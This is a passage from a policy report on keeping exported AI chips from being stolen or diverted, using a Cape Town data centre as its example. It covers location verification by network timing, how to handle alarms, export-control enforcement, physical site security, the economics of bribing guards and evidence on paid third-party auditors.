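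*Characterizing and Avoiding Routing Detours Through Surveillance States* (2016) traced routes from Kenya to popular websites. Some traffic left Kenya and came back, most commonly through Mauritius. A detour through Mauritius in both directions takes at least 61 milliseconds, just over the limit for Nairobi. Some of these detours may be data errors, because the registry that allocates African internet addresses is based in Mauritius, and databases can list a machine at the registry's location instead of its own.

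Delays can also vary widely. *Fortaleza* (2023), a study of a Brazilian city where many undersea cables land, found that traffic to Luanda in Angola went through the United States in some tests but not in others. On links to poorer countries, average delays varied by more than 600 milliseconds. An extra 600 milliseconds adds 60,000 kilometres to the circle's radius, one and a half times the distance around the Earth.

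Network conditions have improved since the older studies. The Internet Society estimated that the share of traffic exchanged locally rose from about 30% in 2012 to 70% in 2020 in both Kenya and Nigeria. An AI data centre is also likely to have much better connections than a university. Cassava, for example, owns Liquid, a large African fibre network, which gives it some control over the route the landmark's messages take. Like any chip owner, though, it could use that control only to make its chips look farther away.

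A seller can test whether a site's network is good enough before shipping any chips. The buyer would connect a cheap test machine, and nearby landmarks would record its usual reply time. If the machine couldn't reply within the limit for its city, the site would need a different provider or a closer landmark. Without such a test, a dishonest owner could choose a slow connection and blame the local network. Honest owners with poor connections would also fall under suspicion, because *Location Verification for AI Chips* lists chips whose location cannot be accurately estimated among those behaving suspiciously.

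### Where to put the landmarks

Cape Town has internet exchanges and an Amazon cloud region, where the system's operator could rent a small virtual server for less than $100 a month. Nairobi, Lagos, Cairo and Casablanca also have exchanges, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that none of the six large cloud companies had a region in those four cities in October 2023, so the operator might have to install its own machines. Huawei opened a cloud region in Cairo in 2024, but American officials would be very unlikely to trust it to time chips.

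Avellar puts the cost of running a worldwide landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If that paid for 500 landmarks, each would cost $5,000 to $25,000 a year. Two in each of the seven host countries would then cost at most $350,000 a year, which is less than Cassava's planned spending per new AI server.

This is much more than the IAPS estimate of under $1 million for setting up a system and running it for several years. At Avellar's price of $5,000 a visit, checking the chips at each of 200 sites would cost less than the landmarks, but only if each site were visited just once a year. The case for timing therefore depends on having many sites to cover, or on wanting to know within days when a server disappears.

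### Thirteen silent servers and one theft

A landmark can't tell a stolen server from a broken one if neither replies. Suppose that 5% of servers miss their daily check for innocent reasons, and that a thief has taken one of the 250:

249 × 5% + 1 ≈ 13 silent servers

If an investigator picked one of the 13 at random, the chance of choosing the stolen server would be about 8%.

Nobody has published the real rate for AI servers. Five per cent is probably too high for network faults alone, because the site would have to lose its connection for 18 days a year. Cable breaks in South Africa on 27 September 2025 disrupted service for Telkom's customers for six hours and cut internet traffic by as much as 50%, according to SecurityBrief. Even a complete outage of that length would be only 0.07% of a year.

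Some outages last longer. Cloudflare, an American company that handles a large share of the world's web traffic, observed more than 180 internet disruptions worldwide in 2025 (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare reports Q4 fall in shutdowns amid outages*). Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) lists causes including cable cuts, a fire, a stray bullet, a rogue contractor who caused power cuts, and government-ordered internet shutdowns during school exams. In March 2024, damage to four undersea cables off Ivory Coast disrupted connections across West Africa, and some repairs took more than a month. allAfrica's *Laying On Thin Water* (2026) warns that sub-Saharan Africa still has too few repair ships.

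A landmark server in the same city as the chips doesn't depend on undersea cables. If the country is cut off for a month, the server can keep timing the chips, store their signed replies and forward them once the connection returns. Landmarks abroad would receive no replies during that month.

Servers also stop responding because of problems inside the building. At full load, a site with 2,000 chips needs about 5 megawatts, or 30,000 litres of diesel a day during a power cut. An operator running short of fuel might sensibly switch off half the servers, which would set off 125 false alarms.

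Technicians also replace faulty chips. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the Cape Town site would replace nine GPUs a year, or one every six weeks. A swap is easy to tell apart from the theft of a server, because only one of the server's eight GPUs stops replying.

The reporting software also creates false alarms. Nvidia's *Usage*, a manual for the program that sends data to Fleet Intelligence, gives commands for stopping the program, running it offline and removing a retired machine from the service. Honest operators need these commands, but anyone hiding a server can use them too.

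### How long to wait

Waiting for several missed checks in a row removes many false alarms, though how many depends on how long innocent faults last. The table compares two cases, both with 5% of servers silent on any given day. In the first, each server has an independent 5% chance of missing each check. In the second, a fault lasts five days on average, so 80% of the servers silent today will still be silent tomorrow.

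| Daily checks missed in a row | Innocent alarms, fresh 5% chance each day | Innocent alarms, five-day faults | Thief's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | Up to 1 day |
| 3 | 0.03 | 8 | Up to 3 days |
| 7 | Almost none | 3 | Up to 7 days |
| 14 | Almost none | 0.7 | Up to 14 days |

Five-day faults are more realistic, since a server that needs a part from Taiwan will stay silent until the part arrives. On that assumption, the seller would have to wait about two weeks before a silent server was more likely to be missing than broken. A container ship from Cape Town to southern China takes longer than that, so officials might still have time to intercept it, but a cargo plane would have landed long before.

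Records of site-wide outages help shorten the wait. If all 250 servers stop replying just as their internet provider reports a cable cut, the seller can treat the outage as one event. The number that come back matters more, because if 249 servers reply once the connection returns and one doesn't, the seller has only one server to investigate.

But an outage gives thieves an opportunity. South African crews already take batteries and generators during long power cuts, and an insider at a data centre would know that nobody would notice one more offline server until the connection returned. A dishonest owner could also unplug the router and claim that a cable had broken. The seller should check whether the provider's other customers lost service. If they did not, a week without reports from the whole site is much more worrying than 13 scattered faults, because someone could have removed all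 2,000 chips.

### Where an alarm can stop

The operator can resolve most alarms by sending a technician to look at the racks, which would take perhaps half an hour for 13 servers. An honest operator has good reason to do this and to call the police if a server is missing. But the technician may have helped the thieves, or the operator may have diverted the server by selling it, so someone outside the company also needs to see the alarm.

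Fleet Intelligence sends its alerts to the operator, who can receive them by email or the messaging service Slack, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. The operator can also mute a type of alert, but only for the entire fleet. The guide doesn't describe any alarm to Nvidia when a server stops reporting.

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to report certain problems with their chips to the authorities. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says companies would hold the location data, with no live feed to officials, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also includes unauthorised use among the things exporters would have to report.

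One silent server would hardly count as credible evidence when a dozen others are silent for innocent reasons. An exporter would have to decide how long to wait and how hard to question a customer who may be about to place a large order. Avellar explains that under existing law, Nvidia and the server makers are generally not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert them. But warning signs create a duty to inquire, so if an exporter ignored a month of silence from 250 servers, prosecutors could later use the alarm records against it.

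Resale makes it harder to know whom to ask about a chip. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a single body know the intended location of each chip, even after several changes of owner. It also proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. At Centurion, where four companies share the work, this would at least send every alarm to the same people.

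BIS would add the alarms to the sources it already uses. Feldgoise listed these for Tavenner as trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks. Waiting long enough before reporting a silent server would keep the number of false alarms manageable. The 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers would fill 12,500 servers, and if 5% were silent on any given day, that would be 625 servers. If BIS heard only about servers that had missed 14 checks, and faults lasted five days on average, it would face about 34 false alarms at a time.

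Thirty-four is still a lot for an agency with about a dozen officers abroad, none of them based in Africa as of 2024. The Trump administration has asked Congress to give BIS $450 million in 2027, nearly double the 2026 budget, but Avellar doubts that even this would fully close the gap.

BIS could check some alarms without sending anyone. Avellar proposes that BIS choose chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. BIS could likewise ask for a GPU from a server that has stopped responding. The United States has a consulate in Cape Town, so an honest operator could comply, and BIS could lend it a spare chip in the meantime. The consulate would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. Avellar suggests starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, so the scheme might not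 reach Cape Town for years.

The local police may never learn of an alarm, because an owner who has diverted chips will not report a crime. The police would have little reason to act unless American officials showed them that a local offence, such as fraud, had occurred.

### Evidence without recovery

Timing records can show that a server replied from Cape Town on 3 March and then stopped replying, but not where it went. An insurer or prosecutor would still find them useful, especially if the operator had certified in June that the server was still in Cape Town.

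If somebody reconnects the server to the internet, a landmark may be able to place it to within about 32 kilometres at best. A circle of that radius covers 3,200 square kilometres, more than the municipality of Cape Town, so the police still wouldn't know which building to search. The server's internet address would be more useful, because police with a court order could ask the internet provider which customer was using it and where they were. This works only if the police where the server is will cooperate and the buyer hasn't disguised the connection.

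Nvidia says its GPUs have no kill switches, so the seller can't switch the server off remotely either. Recovery therefore depends on ordinary police work, and nobody has published figures on how often the police recover stolen AI chips. Once the chips are in China, where owning restricted chips is not a crime, the chance of recovering them is close to zero.

Officials can still punish the people responsible. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies without a foreign court's help, according to Avellar, although a criminal trial would require an arrest and usually extradition. A fine has little effect on a shell company that has already closed, but it matters more to a company that wants to keep buying American hardware.

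### Chips that never connect

A GPU doesn't need an internet connection to train or run a model. Smugglers can keep chips offline for their whole working lives, so no landmark would ever receive a signal from them. A military laboratory would probably keep its chips offline anyway, for secrecy.

Some lawful buyers also keep their machines offline for security. Supporters of the Chip Security Act would let these sites use periodic on-site audits instead, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Smugglers could easily exploit this exemption unless buyers had to apply for it before delivery, explain why they needed to be offline and accept visits. A site that advertises GPUs for rent over the internet would be unlikely to qualify.

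For everyone else, chips that keep failing to reply are a reason to stop selling. Suppose a company orders 12,000 chips and the seller sends them in six batches of 2,000. If the seller holds each batch until the chips from the last one have started replying, a fraudulent buyer can get about 2,000 chips instead of 12,000. This needs no police, customs officers or American inspectors in the host country. It would delay an honest buyer only if installation took longer than the wait for the next batch.

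How much this deters cheating must vary a lot between buyers. Cassava wants roughly 10,000 more chips, worth $600 million at its planned spending, so it would be foolish to risk them to sell one $480,000 server. A company like Janford Realtor, which allegedly existed to make a few purchases and ship them on, has no future purchases to lose. Neither does a night guard, although he may worry about an alarm that goes off while the thieves are still in town.

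### Chips that reply on time for a banned customer

Location verification would not detect remote access to chips, which leaves a large gap. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and any of the chips that stayed in its data centres would have passed a location check every day.

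Tracking can still establish how many chips a provider has available to rent out. If the 2,000 chips in Cape Town were H100s, the November rule would let companies from China and the other listed countries use about 760 of them (38%) without a licence. An auditor who knows how many chips the site has can compare that number with the provider's contracts and invoices. Avellar proposes audits of this kind and rates their likely effectiveness as medium.

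The auditor could also compare the workload data in Fleet Intelligence with the provider's invoices. If the invoices account for 500 chips but all 2,000 have run at full power for three months, the provider needs to explain how the other 1,500 were used. It may have been training its own model or serving a customer it didn't record. The GPU data can't show which, so the auditor would need the provider's customer records and the names of the companies behind the accounts.

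## What does it take to keep chips inside a data centre?

Keeping a server in the building takes locks, guards and records, because a location check can only reveal that the server has gone. South Africa's plan for protecting its passenger railway included 3,100 security staff, walls and fences, according to the government's *Protecting infrastructure is critical to growth*. A site with only one perimeter, like Cassava's in Cape Town, could probably manage with about 40 guards, enough to staff ten posts around the clock.

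### From the fence to the chip

Every barrier delays thieves, but the delay helps guards only if an alarm has already sounded. Suppose a crew needs one minute to cut the fence, three to force the outer door, four to break open the cage around the racks, and ten to unbolt a 130-kilogram server and load it onto a truck. If a sensor on the fence detects the cut, guards have 17 minutes to arrive. If the first alarm sounds when the cage gives way, they have ten minutes.

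For the most sensitive AI sites, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) borrows the US government's response-time limits for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Responders must arrive within five minutes if the material is out in the open, and within 15 if it is in approved locked containers. A 15-minute response would catch the imaginary crew only if the fence had an alarm. Responders often take much longer to reach remote sites in South Africa. Vodacom's chief risk officer, Johan van Graan, blamed slow police responses for repeated thefts at the company's remote towers, according to Engineering News' *Vodacom introduces community-based model to clamp down on battery theft*.

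| Layer | Main threat it addresses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fence, lighting and sensors | Opportunists | An organised crew cuts through or rams the gate |
| Guards | Opportunists and organised thieves | Thieves bribe, threaten or outgun them |
| Vehicle barriers and exit searches | Organised thieves and insiders | The gate guard waves a truck through |
| Entry locks | Outsiders with borrowed or stolen cards | An authorised person is the thief |
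| Caged racks | Contractors and other customers' staff | The thief has the key |
| Two-person rule | A lone insider | The two work together |
| Tamper-evident seals | Insiders and dishonest owners | Nobody checks them, or the thief has spares |
| Cameras with footage stored off site | Insiders | Nobody watches, or someone cuts the cable |
| Serial-number inventory | Insiders and dishonest owners | Someone swaps the stickers |

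Checking vehicles as they leave is particularly useful because a server is too heavy to carry far. The guard at the gate should release a load only if it matches an exit permit, and someone other than the guard or the person moving the goods should sign the permit. Vehicle checks do not work for single GPUs, which fit in a rucksack, so the exit from the server hall also needs bag searches.

Data centres usually control entry with a mantrap, a small lobby with two doors that cannot be open at the same time. A visitor presents a card and perhaps a fingerprint, and sensors detect whether anyone else has followed them in. Inside the hall, steel mesh cages separate one customer's racks from another's. At Centurion, where four companies share the work, the cage key would ideally be held by the company that would lose money if the servers disappeared.

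Seals, cameras and inventories make theft harder to hide, though they do not physically stop anyone. A numbered seal across a server's lid shows whether someone has opened it, provided that a person elsewhere holds the list of numbers. Camera footage should go straight to another city, because a bribed guard can wipe a recorder in the next room. Inventory checks should read each GPU's electronic identity as well as its sticker, because stickers can be removed with a hair dryer, a tool that features in the Supermicro case.

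An owner who wants to divert chips controls the locks and the guards, so only security measures that report to an outsider are useful against them. A host government is even harder to stop, because it can send soldiers or a court order, and private guards will not resist an army. An exporter worried about seizure can limit how many chips it sends and monitor whether they all stop reporting at once.

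### Builders, couriers and repair staff

During construction, the fence has gaps, the building is full of new copper, and hundreds of temporary workers learn where the alarm cables run. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping servers off the site until the locks and cameras work, and by changing every code when the builders leave. Thieves may still come back dressed as contractors. MTN's chief executive said in 2023 that syndicates sometimes used this disguise to steal batteries from the company's towers, according to Engineering News' *MTN ‘hardening’ its sites as vandalism, theft shift from opportunistic incidents*.

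To avoid thefts like those from American warehouses, the operator should have staff at the loading dock check every new server's serial number against the manufacturer's list, then move the servers to a locked hall the day they arrive.

Repairs give technicians a legitimate reason to carry GPUs out of the building. At the failure rate measured at an American supercomputing centre, the Cape Town data centre would replace about nine GPUs a year. A technician who declared four working GPUs faulty would raise the number to 13, and the increase could easily be mistaken for chance. A second person should test each GPU before it leaves, and the manufacturer should confirm that it received the same one.

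The loss of a spare server could go unnoticed because no customers are using it and it isn't due to reply to a landmark. Five spares would be worth $2.4 million at Cassava's planned spending. The operator could plug in each spare once a month to verify its identity and have it reply to the landmark.

Disposal is probably the easiest stage to overlook. A company that upgrades its machines may have 250 old servers in a storeroom, written off in the accounts but still attractive to a buyer who can't get new ones. A recycler's certificate of destruction is weak evidence if nobody saw the shredding. The operator could instead sell the machines back to the manufacturer, or have an independent witness record each GPU's identity before it is destroyed.

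### What a certificate covers

Data centres often advertise a "tier", usually from the Uptime Institute, an American company that certifies them. A Tier III site can keep running while engineers service any part of its power or cooling. That is useful in South Africa, but tiers measure reliability, and a Tier III site could still have poor guards.

The international standard for data centres, ISO/IEC 22237-1 (2021), classifies availability and physical security separately. Part 6 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives the detailed security requirements, which cover unauthorised access, intrusion, fire and other hazards inside and outside the building. It assigns each space a protection class, from Class 1, which is open to the public or nearly so, to Class 4, which admits only named employees who need to be there. One site can contain several classes, so a buyer should ask about the class of the server hall,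 the loading dock and the spares room.

Neither yardstick was written with AI in mind. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard specific to AI data centres and recommended that Western countries develop one. NIST, the US standards agency, has started work on one. A July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers the computing systems but leaves the perimeter, building, supply chain and staff to a companion project. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month included a session on physical and personnel security and a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" (NIST, 2026).

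That title refers to the best-known yardstick for AI security. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. Each level includes the measures below it:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre |
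| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Guards, authorised entry only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Guarded or locked at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, mock break-ins |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | More guards, a log of every entry, no devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone inside, rigorous device inspections |

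SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Since insiders are involved in so many South African depot thefts, SL3 is the lowest level that makes sense for a site there. It is also achievable, because a well-run bank already takes most of the physical measures it requires.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. However, for sites that only run finished models, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design that could be built today with proven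 technology. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to research ideas, which a thief might pick up in a short conversation.

### Copying a model and carrying off a server

SecurityWeek pointed out that a thief can copy model weights without removing the originals, so the owner may never find out. A stolen server is easier to notice because it leaves a gap in the rack and a customer without a machine. The weights may also be worth far more than a server. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, about the price of 160 servers at Cassava's planned spending. Police can return a server if they recover it, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of stolen weights.

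The size of the file helps the defender. Weights for a leading model run to terabytes, too much to memorise or send discreetly. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time needed to copy it depends on the connection:

- at 10 billion bits a second: 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- at 1 million bits a second: 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

A hardware limit on outgoing data can stretch a quick data theft to three months, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits would also cripple legitimate work. A drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, which makes it hard for guards to spot. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) therefore bans devices near the machines, but this would not stop thieves from removing the machines themselves with a forklift.

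The two kinds of protection can conflict. The draft SL5 standard cuts its most sensitive network off from the internet, so chips there could not reply to an outside landmark, and the exporter would have to rely on visits. RAND also wrote its levels for companies that want to protect their own models, so a company that met SL5 in full could still remove its own servers and sell them. A site that runs only freely downloadable models has no secret weights to protect, but its chips are just as attractive to smugglers.

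### Concrete, cabinets and aluminium cable

South Africa's mobile operators have tried hard to make theft more difficult. TechCentral's *MTN blames vandals as it permanently shuts down 53 towers* (2019) reports that MTN permanently closed 53 towers that year because of severe damage, and that Vodacom was losing 1,500 to 2,000 batteries a month.

MTN responded with stronger enclosures, Bluetooth locks, cameras, a national control room and armed response teams. Engineering News' *Theft of base station batteries down 49%, says MTN* gives the results:

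| | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-related theft and vandalism incidents | 2,195 | 1,115 | −49% |
| Batteries stolen | 13,066 | 7,150 | −45% |

Thieves still took about six batteries per incident, so the measures seem to have prevented break-ins without reducing the loss when one succeeded.

The Covid lockdown complicates the comparison. Subtracting MTN's counts for the other three quarters of 2020 from the annual total leaves 198 incidents for April to June, when the lockdown was strictest. Incidents rose to 292 the next quarter as the rules eased, then fell to 153 in the last quarter. That drop to below the lockdown level is the best evidence that the measures worked.

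In August 2022, MTN's head of network operations, Ernest Paul, told TechCentral that battery theft had halved in each of the previous three years. But some thieves who could not get at a tower's batteries were wrecking everything else there, which MTN called "revenge crime". Rebuilding a tower could take a month.

By April 2023, during severe power cuts, MTN was describing vandalism as endemic. In the Eastern Cape, vandals had damaged more than 390 sites since January 2022 and often returned to the same site more than five times. MTN was adding concrete bunkers and high-security cabinets, and replacing copper cable with aluminium in transparent casings to show that they contain no copper. The 2023 figures cover all vandalism, while the 2020 figures cover only battery-related incidents, so comparing them can't establish how much of the earlier gain MTN had lost.

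Vodacom cemented batteries into vaults and housed others in concrete cubes. It estimated its annual losses at up to R140 million in 2019 and about R100 million in late 2024, when van Graan told Daily Investor that battery thefts were stable. South African prices rose by roughly 28% in between, so losses fell by about 44% in real terms. These are Vodacom's own estimates, and they don't separate the effect of the concrete from that of patrols, arrests and fewer power cuts.

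Some of the crime moved to other targets. In 2023 Vodacom reported that thieves were turning to generators, cables, diesel and wheels at its sites. That July, armed robbers stole Vodacom batteries from one of its manufacturing partners, and security teams later recovered 49 of them (Engineering News' *Vodacom rolls out measures to curb rising battery theft and vandalism*). Thieves who can't break into a tower may look for the same batteries at a factory, much as American gangs target servers in transit.

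In Johannesburg, the municipal electricity company, City Power, has signed more than 800 agreements under which residents, businesses and security firms help to protect its equipment. In Greenside, a well-off suburb, residents pay about R450 a month to a security company that patrols the substations and unlocks them only for contractors whom City Power has verified. City Power also replaced the overhead copper there with aluminium, which is worth much less as scrap. A resident told GroundUp, whose article appears in ProtectionWeb's *infrastructure theft Archives* (2025), that thefts were weekly at their worst and are now rare.

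Both changes came in about 2019, so no one can say which helped more. In poorer Jeppe and parts of Cleveland, unarmed volunteers patrol on foot. Thieves have shot at them, and cables are still stolen and damaged every day. Theft across the city was higher in the year to June 2023 than in the year to June 2017, even though Greenside became safer. That is consistent with thieves moving to easier streets, but Jeppe was probably a high-crime area before Greenside hired its guards. No published study has followed the thieves or compared protected streets with similar unprotected ones.

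Hardening a site seems to reduce losses there, at least for a few years, while the national total changes much less. That may be enough for a data-centre owner, who has only one building to protect. The owner can set backup batteries in concrete, but not servers, because technicians have to reach them. Thieves who fail to steal anything are likely to damage the cooling plant in anger.

### Power and fibre beyond the fence

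Damage outside the fence can cost more than a stolen server. At the African rental price of $13.55 an hour for an H100, a day without power or cooling at a fully rented site of 2,000 chips would cost:

2,000 × 24 × $13.55 ≈ $650,000

Many South African operators now buy electricity from private solar and wind farms. Teraco runs Africa's largest data-centre complex, according to TechCabal's *South Africa plans incentives as data centres gain “critical” status*. It is building a 120-megawatt solar plant in the Free State for its sites in Johannesburg and Cape Town. The power will still travel over public lines, as Africa Is a Country's *The grid inside the grid* points out. Private contracts add supply, but thieves can still cut the cables and weaken the pylons that carry it.

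Generating power on site removes that weakness, but a gas or diesel plant needs regular fuel deliveries, and guards have to search every tanker. Two grid connections from different substations help more than two cables in the same trench, because a thief could cut both cables in one night. Fibre links need separate routes for the same reason. MTN has been linking its sites in rings, so that traffic can go the other way round after a cut.

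The alarms, cameras and door locks need their own batteries. If they share a supply with the office lights, a power cut could switch them off when thieves are most active. The operator also has to decide whether the doors unlock or stay locked when the power fails. Fire safety usually requires that people can get out, so the exit needs a guard or a camera that works in the dark.

### Private guards and critical-infrastructure laws

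Police rarely guard commercial data centres, so operators rely on private security companies. The Republic of South Africa's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Act 8 of 2019* (2019) defines the security personnel at a protected site as registered private guards. A site that gains protected status may therefore keep the same guards as before.

For a site to get this status, its owner or the national police commissioner must apply. A council of officials and outside experts then makes a recommendation, and the police minister decides. The minister can classify a site as low, medium or high risk. In February 2026 the finance minister said data centres were as important as ports and electricity, but TechCentral found no sign of a formal declaration under the Act. The promised benefits were investment incentives, but no details were given.

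The Act aims partly to keep security measures at critical sites confidential. This is a sensible precaution against thieves, but it could make it harder for an operator to share guard rosters and camera footage with an American inspector. Anyone who writes inspection rights into a contract should settle what the operator can share before the site applies for protection.

Nigeria has stronger legal protections on paper. Its 2024 order designates data centres as critical national information infrastructure, and the cybercrime law behind it allows up to ten years in prison for offences against such systems. A federal force, the Nigeria Security and Civil Defence Corps, also has a duty to protect important assets. Kenya's 2018 cybercrime law lets officials designate and audit critical information systems, but it mainly concerns hacking, so prosecutors would probably treat the theft of a server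 in Nairobi as ordinary theft or burglary.

South Africa already has harsh penalties. ICASA cited a Cape Town case in which a court sentenced a man to 20 years on each of 25 counts of stealing telecoms equipment, 500 years in total. Longer maximum sentences will not help much where most thieves get away. None of these laws was written to stop owners from selling their own chips to banned buyers, either.

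### What does a guard's help cost?

The industry's minimum wages imply that a junior guard in South Africa earns roughly R7,000 a month, or about $4,600 a year. If a gang that stole an AI server got the same share of its price as copper thieves get for copper, it would make about $58,000, more than 12 years of the guard's pay.

Assume that a guard would want three years' pay, or $13,800, to risk his job and prison. Assume also that half of those approached would agree and the others would refuse and report it. The second figure is a guess, but in the survey of electricity workers in Mangaung, just under half said they would report a colleague for stealing cable. If the gang pays only when everyone has agreed, the sums are:

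| Independent people needed | Total bribes | Left for the gang | Chance that all agree | Average gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,800 | $44,200 | 50% | $22,100 |
| 2 | $27,600 | $30,400 | 25% | $7,600 |
| 3 | $41,400 | $16,600 | 12.5% | $2,100 |

Requiring three people instead of one works mainly because each extra person the gang has to bribe might report it. The gang can afford all three bribes, but the rule cuts its average gain by about 90%, before counting what it would lose through arrests.

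This protection disappears if the three guards already steal together. The gang then needs to approach only their leader, and its chance of success goes back to 50%. If the guards share a single bribe of $13,800, the gang's average gain returns to $22,100, the same as with one guard. Three guards from the same company, on the same shift and under the same supervisor may protect the chips no better than one. The syndicate that took 20 rolls of cable a day from eThekwini's depots could hardly have done so without such a group.

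People from different employers are more likely to be independent of each other. The guard could work for a security company and the technician for the operator, and a controller in another city could release the door after checking the camera. Thiergart and colleagues also quote NIST's advice to rotate the pairs. If a site picks two of its 12 guards at random each night, there are 66 possible pairs, so two bribed guards would still work together five or six nights a year. Rotation works best if nobody learns the roster until the shift begins.

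Higher pay also makes guards more expensive to bribe. Doubling the wages of 40 guards would cost $184,000 a year, less than half the price of one server. If each guard then demanded a bribe of three years' salary at the new rate, two guards would cost the gang $55,200, almost everything it could earn from one server.

Ten servers taken at once would bring the gang $580,000. After three bribes at the original wage, the average gain would be about $67,000 per attempt, three times what the gang could expect from one server and one bribed guard. A site with a two-person rule therefore also needs to limit how much can leave at once, for example with a loading dock that releases one server at a time and an alarm that sounds in another city if a second follows.

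## Can outside inspectors and companies make up for a weak state?

Companies and hired inspectors can count chips and cut off supplies, but they can't search a building or arrest anyone, and they don't want to lose customers. Owners who fear thieves will pay for guards without prompting, so outside monitoring matters most when the owners themselves move the chips or rent them to a banned customer.

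### Who would notice, and who would mind?

| Party | What it can see | What it can withhold | What it gains by looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or server maker | Orders, repairs, site visits, data from monitoring software | Future chips, spare parts, software updates | More sales |
| Foreign operator | Staff, doors, workloads and customers | Its staff and technology | Rent from the customer |
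| Lender | Accounts and collateral | The next instalment of credit | Interest, while the borrower keeps paying |
| Insurer | Security surveys and claims | Theft cover | Premiums |
| Hired inspector | Whatever the contract lets it count | A clean report | Repeat business from whoever pays |

Insurers have the best reason to prevent theft, because they pay for it. Many South African car insurers already won't cover an expensive car against theft unless it has a tracking device, and insurers could demand similar precautions from data centres. But diversion costs them nothing, because an owner who sells his own servers to a smuggler won't file a claim.

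Lenders care about missing chips if the chips secure their loans. They have some influence in Africa, where Hung and colleagues list development finance institutions among the dominant investors in projects worth $12.7 billion. These institutions answer to governments and could require regular chip inventories before paying each instalment. Commercial lenders have less reason to check while repayments arrive on time. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, raised billions of dollars despite its inexperience.

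Nvidia knew more about Megaspeed than most lenders could have. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that Megaspeed passed Nvidia's checks even though it had no revenue and its ownership was unclear. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after US investigators asked for sales records, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The timing suggests that official pressure contributed to the decision, though Nvidia also had its own compliance concerns.

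A big seller may also be able to influence the officials who supervise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed stalled after Nvidia's lawyer contacted investigators. This is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that the account rests mostly on unnamed officials and that Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". According to the joint statement, the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after American agents and Singaporean police had inspected Megaspeed together.

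A seller might prefer not to know whether its chips will be smuggled, because the fine it can expect is probably smaller than its profit. Nvidia keeps roughly 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, and BIS can fine a company that breaks the export rules up to twice the value of the transaction. The expected fine would exceed the profit only if the chance of paying the maximum were above 35% (0.7 ÷ 2). Epoch AI's central estimate is that investigators and journalists detect 25% of smuggled chips, and detection alone doesn't put the seller at fault. The risk of prison and a ruined reputation also deters sellers. In November 2026 Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee export compliance, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales* (2026), but its members still answer to shareholders who profit from sales.

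### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid inspectors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees.

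Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
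- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was below the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not measure how much each one contributed.

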